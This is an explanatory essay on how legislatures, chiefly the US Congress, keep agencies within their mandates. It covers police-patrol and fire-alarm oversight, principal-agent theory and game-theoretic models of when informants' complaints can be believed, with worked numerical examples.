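# Police-patrol oversight, fire-alarm oversight and procedural deck-stacking: how legislatures keep agencies within their mandates, and what could apply to an AI enforcer

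## Why is it hard for a legislature to keep an agency within its mandate?

An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and powers the law gives it, with their limits. Political scientists study how elected politicians keep unelected officials within that mandate under the heading of political control of the bureaucracy. Most of the theory comes from the United States, where Congress often writes statutes in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details, such as how much of a pollutant a factory may emit. The agency's decisions then bind people much as a statute does, though unelected officials make them.

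The Jeffersonians objected to broad delegation from the start, as the political scientist Mathew McCubbins recounts in *Abdication or Delegation?*. They wanted Congress to write concrete and specific statutes, because an official with wide latitude to interpret the law is in effect making it. Their view became the nondelegation doctrine, which holds that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power. Federal regulation spread anyway, from the railroads in the late 1880s to labor and securities markets in the New Deal, and the courts gradually gave up the doctrine. If Congress settled every detail itself, it would also lose the benefit of specialists who work on nothing else. The practical question is whether legislators can delegate and still get roughly what they wanted.

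### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

Political scientists answer this question with a framework borrowed from economics. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes a principal who arranges for an agent to do something that benefits the principal but requires effort or money from the agent. The difficulty arises when the principal cannot perfectly enforce the agent's promise to act in the principal's interest, or can do so only at a cost.

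For example, a patient (the principal) goes to a doctor (the agent) because the doctor knows more about medicine. But the doctor may earn more from an operation than from telling the patient to rest, so the two may want different things. The patient could check the doctor's advice, but a second opinion costs money and reading medical journals takes time. A patient who learned enough medicine to check every decision would have little need for a doctor.

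McCubbins distinguishes two drawbacks of delegation. Agency losses are what the principal loses when the agent makes a different choice than the principal would have made. Agency costs are the agent's pay plus the time and money spent managing and monitoring the agent. Monitoring can reduce agency losses, but it adds to agency costs. Suppose an agency's expertise is worth 100 to a legislature after salaries, and the agency's departures from the legislature's wishes reduce that value by 30. A monitoring program that halves those departures saves 15. If the program costs 20, the legislature ends up with 65 instead of the 70 it would have had without the program. Evidence that an agency strays therefore does not by itself show that legislators have been careless, because they may have sensibly decided that catching it would cost too much.

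McCubbins also gives three conditions that must all hold for agency losses to occur: the agent can act without prior consent, leaving the principal to react to a decision already made; the interests of the agent and principal conflict; and the principal has no effective check on what the agent does. In theory, a legislature that can remove any one of these conditions has largely solved its problem.

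### Hidden action and hidden knowledge

In *The Logic of Delegation*, Kiewiet and McCubbins (1991) distinguish two quite different ways an agent can know more than its principal: hidden action, where the principal cannot see all that the agent does, and hidden information, where the principal cannot know all that the agent knows. Hidden information is also called hidden knowledge, especially when it concerns the consequences of a decision.

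If a patient suspects that a doctor only skimmed the test results, the problem is hidden action, and a camera in the office would settle it. It is harder for the patient to judge whether an operation is really necessary, because the camera would show the doctor recommending it but not whether the recommendation was right.

Agencies present both problems. If an environmental agency reports 1,000 factory inspections but carries out only 600, an auditor with the travel records can discover the discrepancy. The agency might also propose an emissions limit and describe it as the strictest that industry can afford. Legislators may then have no idea whether a tighter limit would have closed ten plants or none, even if every document is public and every inspection genuine.

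Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that hidden knowledge decides whether delegation fails. Legislatures nearly always keep the power to reject an agency's proposals and to reward or punish its officials. That power does little for legislators who cannot tell a proposal that helps them from one that harms them. They can look for the answer in three places, and each has a drawback:

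- They can monitor the agency directly, which eats up time and throws away much of the gain from having specialists.
- They can ask the agency, which probably has the information but may not want to share it.
- They can ask a knowledgeable outsider, such as a regulated company, which spares them the work but may have its own reasons to mislead them.

Lupia and McCubbins simplify American government by treating the legislature as a single actor. The House, the Senate and the president might all know what an agency has done and still disagree about whether to stop it. McCubbins points out that an agency can sometimes protect its policy by pleasing just one player who can block new legislation. Knowing what an agency has done is therefore necessary for controlling it, but may not be enough when several principals share the power to act.

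### Drift, and control before and after the fact

In McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's account, the principal is the enacting coalition, the legislators and the president whose agreement produced the law. Political scientists use the term bureaucratic drift for an agency's movement away from the policy the coalition agreed on. Drift can occur without laziness or corruption. Officials who care more about clean air than the coalition did will drift toward stricter rules, while officials who depend on industry for information and cooperation may drift toward looser ones.

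Legislators can counter drift by setting limits before the agency acts (ex ante control) or by detecting, correcting or punishing what it has already done (ex post control). In advance, a statute may fix exactly who receives a benefit and how much, which leaves the agency no discretion over the payments, or it may include a sunset clause, under which the agency's authority expires unless the legislature renews it. Afterward, Congress can overturn a decision with a new law or cut the budget of the office responsible.

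Officials who expect punishment adjust their decisions beforehand, which McCubbins calls the law of anticipated reactions. This makes control hard to measure. If Congress never punishes an agency, the agency may be obeying out of fear, or nobody may be paying attention. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting punishments, so they have to compare what the agency decided with what Congress wanted.

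Three methods of control recur in this literature. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff examine a sample of the agency's work themselves, mostly after the agency has acted, to look for violations. In deck-stacking, legislators design the agency's procedures in advance so that its decisions favor the interests the law was meant to serve. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature writes rules in advance that let affected people detect violations and complain, but any correction comes afterwards.

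### The American institutions

Congress does much of its oversight through committees, each responsible for certain subjects and the agencies that deal with them. A 1946 law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), requires committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carry out the laws. The committees' most visible tool is the hearing, at which members question officials and other witnesses.

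Feinstein (2018) gives an example in *Congress in the Administrative State*. After failed Firestone tires caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress in 2000 ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set up, by mid-2002, a system for collecting and analyzing manufacturers' data on accident claims. The agency was slow to act, and in 2002 a House subcommittee summoned its administrator and criticized the delay. The agency finished the first phase nine months later. The subcommittee could not have imposed a penalty itself, because only the full Congress can pass a law, but its criticism carried an implied threat that Congress might pass one. Feinstein draws only limited conclusions from this episode, because nobody knows how the agency would have behaved without the hearing.

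Congress can also constrain an agency through its funding. The appropriations subcommittees, which write the spending bills, question agency heads about their budgets every year. Congress can add an appropriations rider to these bills, a clause that forbids an agency to spend money on a particular rule or activity. The agency keeps its legal authority but cannot pay anyone to use it while the rider is in effect.

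Congress gets information about agencies from two kinds of professional watchdog. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs for Congress. Since 1990 it has monitored operations at high risk of waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, and it typically updates its High-Risk List every two years. Inspectors general work inside the agencies, which they audit, investigate, inspect and evaluate (Congressional Research Service, *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, 2026). Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025), also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a built-in tension: inspectors are supposed to be independent, yet they belong to the agencies they examine and report to agency leaders as well as to Congress.

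Inspectors general are also a weaker check on the executive than the organization chart suggests, because the president can dismiss them. The president must first give Congress 30 days' written notice, according to the website Legis1. In late January 2025, the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies lost their jobs, Kofsky and Prince (2025) reported in *Inspector general vacancies after Trump firings draw questions about agency oversight*, and many of the offices had no leader in early February.

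The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. Under its best-known procedure, notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and responds to them before the rule becomes final. The agency must also address the evidence it receives and explain how that evidence relates to its decision. People harmed by a decision can often sue for judicial review. A court can strike the decision down if the agency exceeded its powers, broke the required procedures or acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious," but it generally cannot write a replacement rule.

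### Weber and the charge of neglect

In *Bureaucracy*, an essay published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber compared the politician to a "dilettante facing the expert," whether officials served a parliament, a king or the people themselves. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, but they came to nothing because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber argued that officials also widen their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and that they resist a parliament's own investigations because a poorly informed parliament is powerless.

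Lupia and McCubbins read Weber as claiming that delegation amounts to abdication, because a legislature that hands a decision to experts has given it away. Weber is more guarded. He leaves open whether bureaucracy's power is growing in modern states, and he denies that being indispensable makes officials powerful, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies too. He thought that a constitutional king often influenced administration more than an absolute one, because an absolute king hears only from officials while a constitutional king also benefits from public criticism. If he is right, a political master's weakness against officials depends a good deal on whether the master also hears from other people.

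Scholars who observed legislators were similarly pessimistic about Congress. Bibby (1966) and Ogul (1976) studied a handful of committees and concluded that the committees did too little oversight to evaluate agencies or influence their decisions, as MacDonald (2023) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*. Ogul's evidence in *Congress Oversees the Bureaucracy* included nearly a hundred interviews with members, committee staff, lobbyists and executive officials.

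One explanation for the neglect is that everyone in Congress shares the benefits of oversight, while the member who does it gives up the time. Suppose an investigation would take one member 100 hours and be worth 2 hours of work to each of the 435 members of the House. The House as a whole would gain the equivalent of 870 hours, but the member who investigated would give up 100 hours for a benefit worth 2, so each member leaves it to somebody else. The Wilson Center lecture *Congressional Oversight* adds that most members came to Washington to make new laws, and that digging through old ones annoys the interests that profit from them.

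Some scholars also suspected that committees, agencies and interest groups had formed "iron triangles," in which the agency gives the interest group influence over policy, the group gives committee members money and electoral support, and the committee protects the agency's budget. In that case, more oversight by the same committee would not help much, because the committee is part of the arrangement.

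Scholars disagree about how much oversight Congress does, partly because they count different things. By the usual measure, days of hearings on matters other than pending bills, oversight rose sharply from the mid-1970s. But MacDonald read the chairs' opening statements in a sample of 365 such hearings by one House committee between 1969 and 2018, and found that about 45% involved no scrutiny of an agency. One, for example, was about the soaring price of car insurance, which no federal agency regulated. A sample from one committee can't show how much oversight Congress as a whole does, but it does make raw counts of hearings hard to trust. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) defines oversight more widely, as a series of actions, and concludes that Congress oversees the executive far more often than scholars had thought. Complaints of neglect continue, however. *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen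 Its Oversight in 2026* (2026), from POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, says sustained oversight hearings have become less frequent.

In the 1980s several political scientists disputed the assumption behind this complaint, that a legislature controls an agency only by watching it. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that critics had mistaken legislators' preference for fire alarms over police patrols for neglect. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast went further, arguing that well-chosen procedures could keep an agency close to the coalition's wishes even if the coalition's members did not know what the agency was doing. Lupia and McCubbins later objected that pessimists had assumed legislators could not overcome the experts' advantage, while optimists had assumed they would because they had the tools. Neither side had shown when a legislator who relies on other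 people's reports can learn enough from them to act.

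## What is the difference between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight?

The two terms come from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their staff check a sample of an agency's work. These checks are meant to discourage violations as well as find them, since officials know their work may be checked. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the tools as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings.

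In fire-alarm oversight, Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies, and they can complain to the agency, the courts or Congress itself. Congress typically supports this by requiring agencies to publish their decisions and by giving citizens and groups the right to take part in making those decisions and legal standing to sue.

Suppose Congress wants workplace inspectors to fine small firms no more than the law allows. Under police-patrol oversight, committee staff might pull 200 inspection files and check the fines. Under fire-alarm oversight, Congress might give every fined firm the right to see its file and appeal. Staff would then hear only about fines that firms thought worth disputing, and might not hear about most of those, since an appeals board or a court could settle them.

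In everyday usage, "fire-alarm" has a looser meaning. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, a summary of a study by Elaine Kamarck, uses it for Congress reacting to a surprise scandal. Under the 1984 definition, a firm that wins its appeal has used a fire alarm even if no member of Congress ever hears of the appeal.

### Why legislators might prefer complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz assume that members of Congress want to get credit for benefits that reach their potential supporters and avoid blame for costs. Members also have little time, and patrols earn them little credit for the time they spend.

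Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. Of these, 100 violate the law's goals, and 20 of those violations hurt someone who would complain. Legislative staff who check 500 decisions at random should expect to find five violations, only one of which would have led to a complaint. They will have spent most of their time on decisions that were fine and missed 19 of the 20 cases in which a constituent would have thanked them for helping. With a fire alarm, the people hurt in all 20 cases bring their complaints to the staff. The complainants pay for the evidence and the lawyers, and agencies and courts handle much of the work, so an alarm can cost legislators little even if the total cost is high.

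This is why McCubbins and Schwartz thought critics had mistaken a choice of method for neglect. They expected alarms to predominate but patrols to continue.

The premise about credit is weaker than it looks. Jennifer Selin and Grace Moore's *Keeping tabs on the executive* cites 2020 research which found that constituents reward legislators of either party for visible oversight, and a patrol can be visible too. Members also sometimes patrol without much of an audience. In 2011 Senator Claire McCaskill held a hearing, in a half-empty room, on whether food-service contractors were overcharging the government, a subject she called "not the sexiest in Washington." Shortly afterward Congress adjusted the Agriculture Department's contracting authority. Selin and Moore suggest that members hold such hearings to show other politicians and officials that they will work to change a policy.

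Members have little time for patrols, but staff and auditors can read most of the documents for them. One committee staffer told Selin and Moore "tell us something to look into and we'll do it," and added that nobody should expect a hearing. Patrols take more of members' time when members have fewer staff, and in 1995 the new Republican majority cut committee staffs in half.

The best-supported premise of fire-alarm oversight is that complainants bear the cost, though this is also where its problems start. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that interest groups not only raise the alarm but also subsidize the work of sympathetic legislators who take up their case.

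### What suits legislators and what serves the public

A system that complainants pay for works best for people who can pay. A manufacturer that loses $1 million to an agency's error will readily spend $50,000 on lawyers. If another error costs a million consumers $2 each, the total loss is twice as large, but nobody hires a lawyer over $2, and most of the victims will never notice. Bawn points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that Congress can make access to the agency cheaper for particular groups. It will presumably do so for the groups it wants to help, which may not be the ones the agency harms most.

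In the example of the agency with 100 violations, the alarm left 80 uncorrected. Legislators lose nothing by this, because no voter would have rewarded them for fixing violations that nobody complained about. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe similarly objected that rational legislators care about an agency's drift only when they have an electoral reason to, so alarms will not lead them to correct every agency that strays. The 1984 argument can therefore explain why legislators like alarms, but it does not show that alarms keep agencies within their mandates.

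McCubbins and Schwartz also defended the stronger claim. They argued that statutes often state their goals so vaguely that nobody can say whether an agency has violated them until somebody complains, and that the complaint gives Congress a chance to spell out what it wants. This seems right for a law that tells an agency to set "reasonable" fees. But the argument becomes circular if it is extended to define a violation as whatever provokes a complaint, since alarms would then catch every violation. An inspector who quietly stops visiting remote mines has broken the law whether or not any miner notices. McCubbins and Schwartz also take complaints at face value, though complainants may have reasons to exaggerate.

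### Are inspectors general and auditors patrols or alarms?

Inspectors general don't fit either definition neatly, because they are neither part of Congress nor among the people an agency's decisions affect. The Congressional Research Service illustrates fire alarms with the 2014 scandal over waiting times at veterans' health facilities. CNN and the department's inspector general both reported on the delays, and Congress learned that veterans had died while waiting for care, then investigated and passed legislation. The inspector general's report worked like a fire alarm for Congress, but an inspector general who audits a sample of clinics that nobody has complained about is doing police-patrol oversight.

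The Government Accountability Office is closer to Congress, and the law requires it to investigate when either chamber or any committee asks. But a committee may ask because a constituent complained. It makes sense to classify these cases by what prompted the inquiry and whose time and money went into the search, rather than by office.

| Inquiry | What prompts it | Who searches, and who pays | Closest to |
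|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget hearing | The calendar | Members and staff, at public expense | Patrol |
| Inspector general's audit of a random sample | The inspector general's own choice | The inspector general, at public expense | Delegated patrol |
| GAO review that a committee requests unprompted | The committee's own choice | GAO, at public expense | Delegated patrol |
| GAO review that a committee requests after complaints | Complaints | Complainants first, then GAO | Alarm, then patrol |
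| Company's lawsuit against an agency | Harm to the company | The company, at its own expense | Alarm |

Delegated patrols are valuable because they can find violations even when no one has complained and no victims have organized. Legislators still have to decide whether to act on the findings.

Many real episodes mix the two methods. In July 2019 the news organization ProPublica raised the alarm by revealing a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrant deaths. A House committee then opened an investigation that used the methods of a patrol. Its staff reviewed posts and emails, drew on inspector general reports, and published their findings more than two years later without holding a hearing on the group.

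### Which method does Congress use?

If the 1984 argument is right, Congress should rely heavily on complaints and do fairly little monitoring of its own. The rise in oversight hearings from the 1970s seems to count against this, and Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1991) found that committee staffs also actively collected information about programs. The best-known studies of congressional neglect used evidence from before most of this growth. Aberbach's later figures, reported in the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*, show that committees met less often in the 1990s but devoted a larger share of their meetings, almost a third, to oversight. Aberbach also found that oversight brought members adequate political rewards, though smaller than those from some other activities.

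MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite Aberbach's work and a 2013 study by Balla and Deering on classifying hearings as patrols or alarms as evidence that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. This counts against the view that Congress leaves nearly all monitoring to complainants. But MacDonald and McGrath also note that committees often use oversight to respond to alarms from dissatisfied groups, so an increase in hearings could mean either more patrols or more responses to alarms.

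Budget hearings are about as close as Congress gets to pure police-patrol oversight, because they are held whether or not anyone has complained. In the House committee that MacDonald studied, these hearings became much less extensive. At a hearing on the Energy Department's budget in 1981–1982, the committee questioned eight officials over five days. In 13 of the 15 such hearings between 1999 and 2018, the Secretary of Energy was the only witness. The share of all the committee's hearings on matters other than bills that had no executive-branch witness stayed below 20% from 1969 to 1982 and reached almost 60% in 2017–2018. Staff cuts cannot fully explain the decline, because the number of officials testifying began to fall in the late 1980s, before the cuts. Other committees may have behaved differently.

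Much monitoring also happens outside hearings. Selin and Moore examined the main oversight committee in each chamber from 1999 to 2021. The two committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, received 6,248 documents from GAO and produced 744 oversight reports. Only about 42% of the reports were connected to a hearing. A one-page report disclosed that the Energy Department planned to buy $13,000 treadmills for couriers of nuclear materials who were training to run a mile. Much of this monitoring looks like patrol work, though the committees may not have read every GAO document they received. The number of documents has also fallen. The House committee received an average of 271 a year from GAO under its first chair in the period and 87 a year in the last Congress.

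Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, report that committees tend to pay less attention to the executive branch when their own party holds the White House. This fits the assumption that members seek credit and avoid blame, but it disadvantages constituents whose complaints would embarrass the majority's own president.

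On balance, Congress has patrolled more than you would expect from the 1984 argument, at least through its staff and auditors. I don't think anyone can tell from these counts whether fire alarms are still the main form of oversight, because most complaints go to agencies and courts and don't appear in committee records.

### When several committees could do the work

Someone in Congress still has to read even a perfect complaint, check it and put pressure on the agency. Several committees may share that job, and each may leave it to the others, just as individual members do. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models this with two principals who value the same project. The agency knows how cheaply it could carry out the project, but the principals see only the final cost, not how much of it was avoidable. Each principal can pay for an audit that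 may reveal this, and both learn what it finds.

Suppose the truth is worth 100 to each of two committees, and an audit has a 50% chance of revealing it. One audit is worth 50 to each, or 100 to the two together. If it costs 80, the committees would jointly gain from buying it, but neither will pay 80 for a benefit of 50. Neither committee audits the agency, even though they agree completely about what they want from it.

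Now suppose an audit costs 24.5. One committee's audit gives a 50% chance of learning the truth. A second raises that to 75%, which is worth 25 to the committee conducting it, so both committees audit and their joint gain after costs is 101. If better methods then raise each audit's chance of success to 60%, a second audit adds only 24 percentage points, which is worth less than its cost. One committee stops auditing, the chance of learning the truth falls from 75% to 60%, and the joint gain falls to 95.5. Gailmard shows more generally that better oversight tools can leave the overseers worse off, because each has more reason to rely on the other.

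Committees' appetite for publicity reduces this free-rider problem. A member who crusades against waste gets the headlines personally, and in Gailmard's model such private benefits give a committee a reason to audit even though other benefits of oversight are shared. The free-rider problem affects both patrols and alarms whenever legislators must spend time or favors to get information. Depending on how much they must spend, the model produces either as much oversight as the principals jointly want or too little, so Ogul's complaint of neglect and McCubbins and Schwartz's defense could each be right in different circumstances.

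### When results are enough

*Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) models when a presidential administration is better off judging an official by whether a project worked than spending resources to monitor the official's effort. The paper calls the first approach fire-alarm oversight, which stretches the term because nobody has to complain, and the second police-patrol oversight.

In the model, an official may be skilled or unskilled, and neither the official nor the administration knows which. Skill and effort both make a project more likely to succeed, but the official would rather avoid effort. Monitoring sometimes produces proof that an official shirked, but never against one who worked. The administration then keeps or replaces the official for a second period. Alexander and Holloway compare officials whom the administration can fire at will with those it can fire only with proof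 of shirking. They also compare officials from the administration's own party with opponents, and assume that the administration would always prefer to replace an opponent.

For their diagrams, they assume that three quarters of officials are skilled, that effort raises the average chance of success from 37.5% to 87.5%, and that monitoring catches a shirker two thirds of the time.

- **An ally whom the administration can fire at will** keeps the job if the project succeeds. Effort raises that chance by 50 percentage points, so the ally works if effort costs less than half of what the job is worth. The administration never pays for monitoring, because it can act on the result alone.
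- **An opponent whom it can fire at will** loses the job whatever happens, and so makes no effort.
- **A protected opponent** can keep the job for certain by working. If the administration always monitored, the opponent would work whenever effort cost less than two thirds of the job's value. But an administration certain that the opponent was working would stop paying to monitor, and the opponent would then stop working. When both costs are low enough, each side therefore does its part only some of the time.
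- **A protected ally** has a weaker reason to work, because the administration will keep an ally whose project succeeds even after catching that ally shirking. Constant monitoring would induce effort only if it cost less than about 42% of the job's value.

Judging by results therefore works best with allies whom the administration can freely dismiss. Opponents have a reason to make an effort only if their jobs are protected. Protection also gives the administration a reason to monitor them, since it needs proof before it can fire them. Alexander and Holloway suggest that job protection would produce better results at an agency like the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican White House.

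The officials in this model care only about keeping their jobs and avoiding effort. Civil servants who believe in their agency's mission might work hard even when they expect to be fired, which would weaken this argument for protecting them. The administration also needs to see the result before it decides whom to keep. That is realistic for a website due by October, but much less so for a limit on a pollutant whose health effects take twenty years to appear.

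## When can a legislature believe a complaint about an agency?

A trucking company that tells Congress a new safety rule will bankrupt small carriers may be right, or it may just dislike the rule. McCubbins and Schwartz took such complaints at face value. In 1994 Lupia and McCubbins modeled when a legislature can learn from an informant who may be lying. Anyone who reports on an agency has the opportunity to lie, so they focused on whether the informant has a motive.

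### How the model works

In the model, each policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1, which could run from the loosest emissions limit to the strictest. Each player has a favorite point and loses more the further the final policy is from it. A legislature whose favorite point is 0.5 gets a payoff of −0.3 from a policy at 0.2 and 0 from a policy at 0.5.

Everyone knows the location of the status quo, sq. The agency has proposed replacing it with a new policy, o, but the legislature faces the problem of hidden knowledge and does not know where o lies. The game then has four steps:

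1. An informant who knows where o lies tells the legislature that o is "better" or "worse" for it than the status quo. The informant can lie.
2. With probability v, a verifier reveals where o really lies. An informant caught lying pays a penalty t, so the expected penalty for a lie is t × v.
3. The legislature decides whether to pay for an investigation of its own, a police patrol that always reveals o.
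4. The legislature accepts o or keeps the status quo.

The informant can be an interest group, a constituent or the agency itself. Delegation amounts to abdication if the legislature learns too little from these informants to tell helpful proposals from harmful ones.

### Four reasons to believe an informant

An informant may tell the truth because the expected penalty for lying exceeds the gain. If the penalty is 0.5 and the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.1, and no informant will lie to gain less than that. So when the legislature hears "better," it can rule out that the proposal, o, is slightly worse than the status quo, because the informant would gain too little from the lie. The proposal could still be much worse, since the informant might then gain enough to justify lying. The penalty can be small or uncertain, but liars must face some chance of being caught and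 punished.

Legislators can also learn from actions that take a lot of time or money, including the agency's own. An agency that spends two years and much of its budget on a rule presumably expects the rule to change something. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency had to write testing requirements for a chemical before it could write a rule regulating it. Legislators can infer from this effort that the change is probably large, but not whether they would like it.

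A legislature has more reason to believe an informant who wants what it wants, because that informant has nothing to gain by misleading it. But legislators may misjudge which informants share their preferences.

Finally, the informant's report may be verifiable. Verification makes liars more likely to be penalized, and it sometimes lets the legislature learn the truth directly. Doubling the chance of verification (v) is therefore more useful than doubling the penalty for lying (t), although both double the expected penalty.

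Except in extreme cases, none of these conditions is necessary or sufficient on its own. Strengthening one never makes the legislature less likely to make the choice it would have made with full information. If all four are missing and an investigation would take too many resources, the legislature gives up control over the agency when it delegates.

### A worked example

Lupia and McCubbins illustrate the model with a legislature at 0.5, a status quo at 0.2 and an agency at 0.1. The legislature prefers any proposal between 0.2 and 0.8 to the status quo, while the agency wants to move policy toward 0.1.

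Suppose first that there is no informant, the agency loses nothing by making a proposal, and the legislature thinks o is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line. The average distance from 0.5 is then 0.25, so the legislature expects −0.25 from accepting, compared with −0.3 from the status quo, and it accepts. But the agency has proposed its own favorite, 0.1, so the legislature ends up with −0.4.

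An investigation would have prevented this. A legislature that always learned the truth would accept only proposals between 0.2 and 0.8, and its expected payoff would be −0.21. Investigating is therefore worth 0.04 to the legislature, which will accept the proposal without investigating if an investigation costs more than that.

Now suppose a proposal costs the agency 0.05. The agency would not propose a change of 0.05 or less, so the legislature can rule out everything between 0.15 and 0.25. Accepting now seems to be worth about −0.244 (the paper prints −0.238), and the legislature makes the same mistake. At a cost of 0.1, the agency would not make the proposal, because moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 gains it only 0.1. But that cost would also stop an agency at 0.3, whose proposal the legislature would have welcomed.

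The next example adds an informant whose favorite point is 0.1, like the agency's. The legislature doesn't know this and thinks there is an 80% chance that the informant is a friend at 0.5 and a 20% chance that the informant is at 0.1. Lying carries no penalty, and the informant says the proposal is "better."

A friend would say so if o were between 0.25 and 0.8, a range 0.55 wide. An informant at 0.1 would say so if o were below 0.15. Weighting each width by the probability of that type gives 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the message is true with probability 0.44/0.47, or about 94%. Accepting now seems worth about −0.157. The paper gives −0.167 because its formula for updating beliefs is cruder, but with either figure the legislature accepts and gets −0.4 again.

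The informant's reassurance also makes the legislature less willing to investigate, because it lowers the value of an investigation from about 0.043 to 0.008. If investigating reduced the legislature's payoff by 0.02, a legislature without an informant would have investigated, rejected the proposal and ended up with −0.32. The legislature with an informant does badly in this case, but over all the proposals it might have faced, the informant still helps on average, raising its expected payoff from −0.244 to −0.225 if it never investigates.

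Finally, if the expected penalty rises to 0.1, the informant no longer benefits from lying, because moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1 gains the informant only 0.1. The informant therefore sends the message "worse." Accepting now seems to be worth about −0.348, so the legislature would keep the status quo. The agency foresees this and makes no proposal, since a failed one would leave it 0.05 worse off.

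| Situation | What accepting seems to be worth | Legislature's decision | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No informant, free proposals | −0.25 | Accept | −0.4 |
| No informant, proposals cost 0.05 | −0.244 | Accept | −0.4 |
| Informant says "better," no penalty | −0.157 | Accept | −0.4 |
| Informant says "worse," expected penalty 0.1 | −0.348 | Reject | −0.3 |

The same penalty would not stop every false alarm. Suppose an agency proposed 0.5, exactly what the legislature wants, and an informant at 0.1 would lose 0.3 if the proposal passed. If the verifier appears one time in ten, calling the proposal "worse" saves the informant 0.27 on average, against a penalty of 0.1. The informant will lie, and nine times out of ten the legislature will reject its own favorite policy. A penalty that deters people from hiding a modest violation may be far too small to deter them from lying about a good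 decision that hurts them badly.

### Informants whose bias is no secret

In this example the informant probably wants what the legislature wants, but the legislature can't be sure. Bawn replied that regulatory politics rarely looks like that. The main informants are usually the winners and losers from a regulation, such as polluters and people who suffer from pollution. Congress and the agency both have to balance these groups, so the policies they prefer usually lie between those the groups want. Congress also knows what each group wants. Legislators have little doubt that the Sierra Club prefers stricter air standards than the National Coal Association does, but they may be much less sure what the current standards achieve.

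Bawn's first point is more encouraging for the legislature. An extreme informant can be very useful if the legislature knows which way the informant leans. In the example, an environmental group at 1 favors the strictest possible limit. It will call a proposal "worse" only if the proposal is looser than the status quo, and every such proposal is also worse for the legislature. So when the agency proposes 0.1, the group objects and the legislature can safely believe it, without any penalty or verifier. The group's praise is less reliable, because it also likes limits that the legislature would find far too strict, but "better" is still true about three times in four.

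But an informant's claim that a rule is better than current policy doesn't help legislators much if they don't know what current policy does. Lupia and McCubbins assume that legislators do know this. Bawn also noted that the model shows how much legislators would learn from a given set of institutions, but not which institutions they would choose to set up, so it can't show that Congress will build good alarms.

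### Informants who check each other

The model includes a verifier who always tells the truth, but real legislatures have to find one. Congress has the Government Accountability Office, but Lupia and McCubbins also suggest setting informants against each other, so that a group that exaggerates risks being exposed by an opponent. This works only if the opponent can change legislators' minds. If they trust neither side, adding a second informant doesn't make the first more honest.

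Proof therefore matters as much as rivalry. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) shows this with a model of voters and an elected official. An election challenger wants voters to hear that the incumbent made a mistake. If voters can't check the claim, the challenger will make it whether or not it is true, and voters should ignore it. If they can check it easily, the challenger will report every real mistake and keep quiet about successes. The incumbent will advertise the successes, so voters learn everything that either side can prove. Cameron and Gordon compare this to a trial in which the prosecution presents the incriminating evidence and the defense presents the rest.

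An interest group is a less reliable opponent because it cares about a policy rather than who holds office. Cameron and Gordon expect the civil engineers' association, for example, to give American bridges, roads and airports a failing grade every time. Voters learn little from another failing grade, though silence from the association might be good news. When an incumbent adopts the policy a group wants and it turns out badly, both the group and the incumbent have a reason to hide the evidence.

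The same thing could happen between an agency and a company it regulates. If the agency quietly lets the company off, neither will complain, so a legislature that relies on them to check each other won't hear about it. The legislature needs an informant who knows about the deal and is harmed by it.

### When only one kind of mistake brings complaints

Complaints can mislead legislators even if every complaint is true. Cameron and Gordon point out that students complain to a professor about a teaching assistant's unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models agencies whose clients behave the same way.

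Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 50 applicants and wrongly pays another 50. Only the 50 who were refused have reason to complain. A legislature that judges the office by complaints will hear about at most half of its mistakes, and an official can keep a clean record by paying everyone. Prendergast argues that some of the habits people hate in bureaucracies, such as ignoring complaints and rarely overturning decisions, may be the best available response to problems like this. This is a problem for fire-alarm oversight, since an agency that ignores complaints may be doing what a well-informed legislature would want, or may just be protecting itself.

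Lopsided information can also distort the legislature's behavior. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) models a principal who decides when to intervene by listening to the media, interest groups and constituents. If these sources report some kinds of problem more readily than others, the principal adopts equally lopsided rules for intervening, and regulation becomes biased and inconsistent. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn, 1998) attributes the bias to signals and oversight tools that are too crude for the complexity of what the agency regulates.

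Officials can anticipate complaints, and Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that even public-spirited officials will make inefficient decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes from the public.

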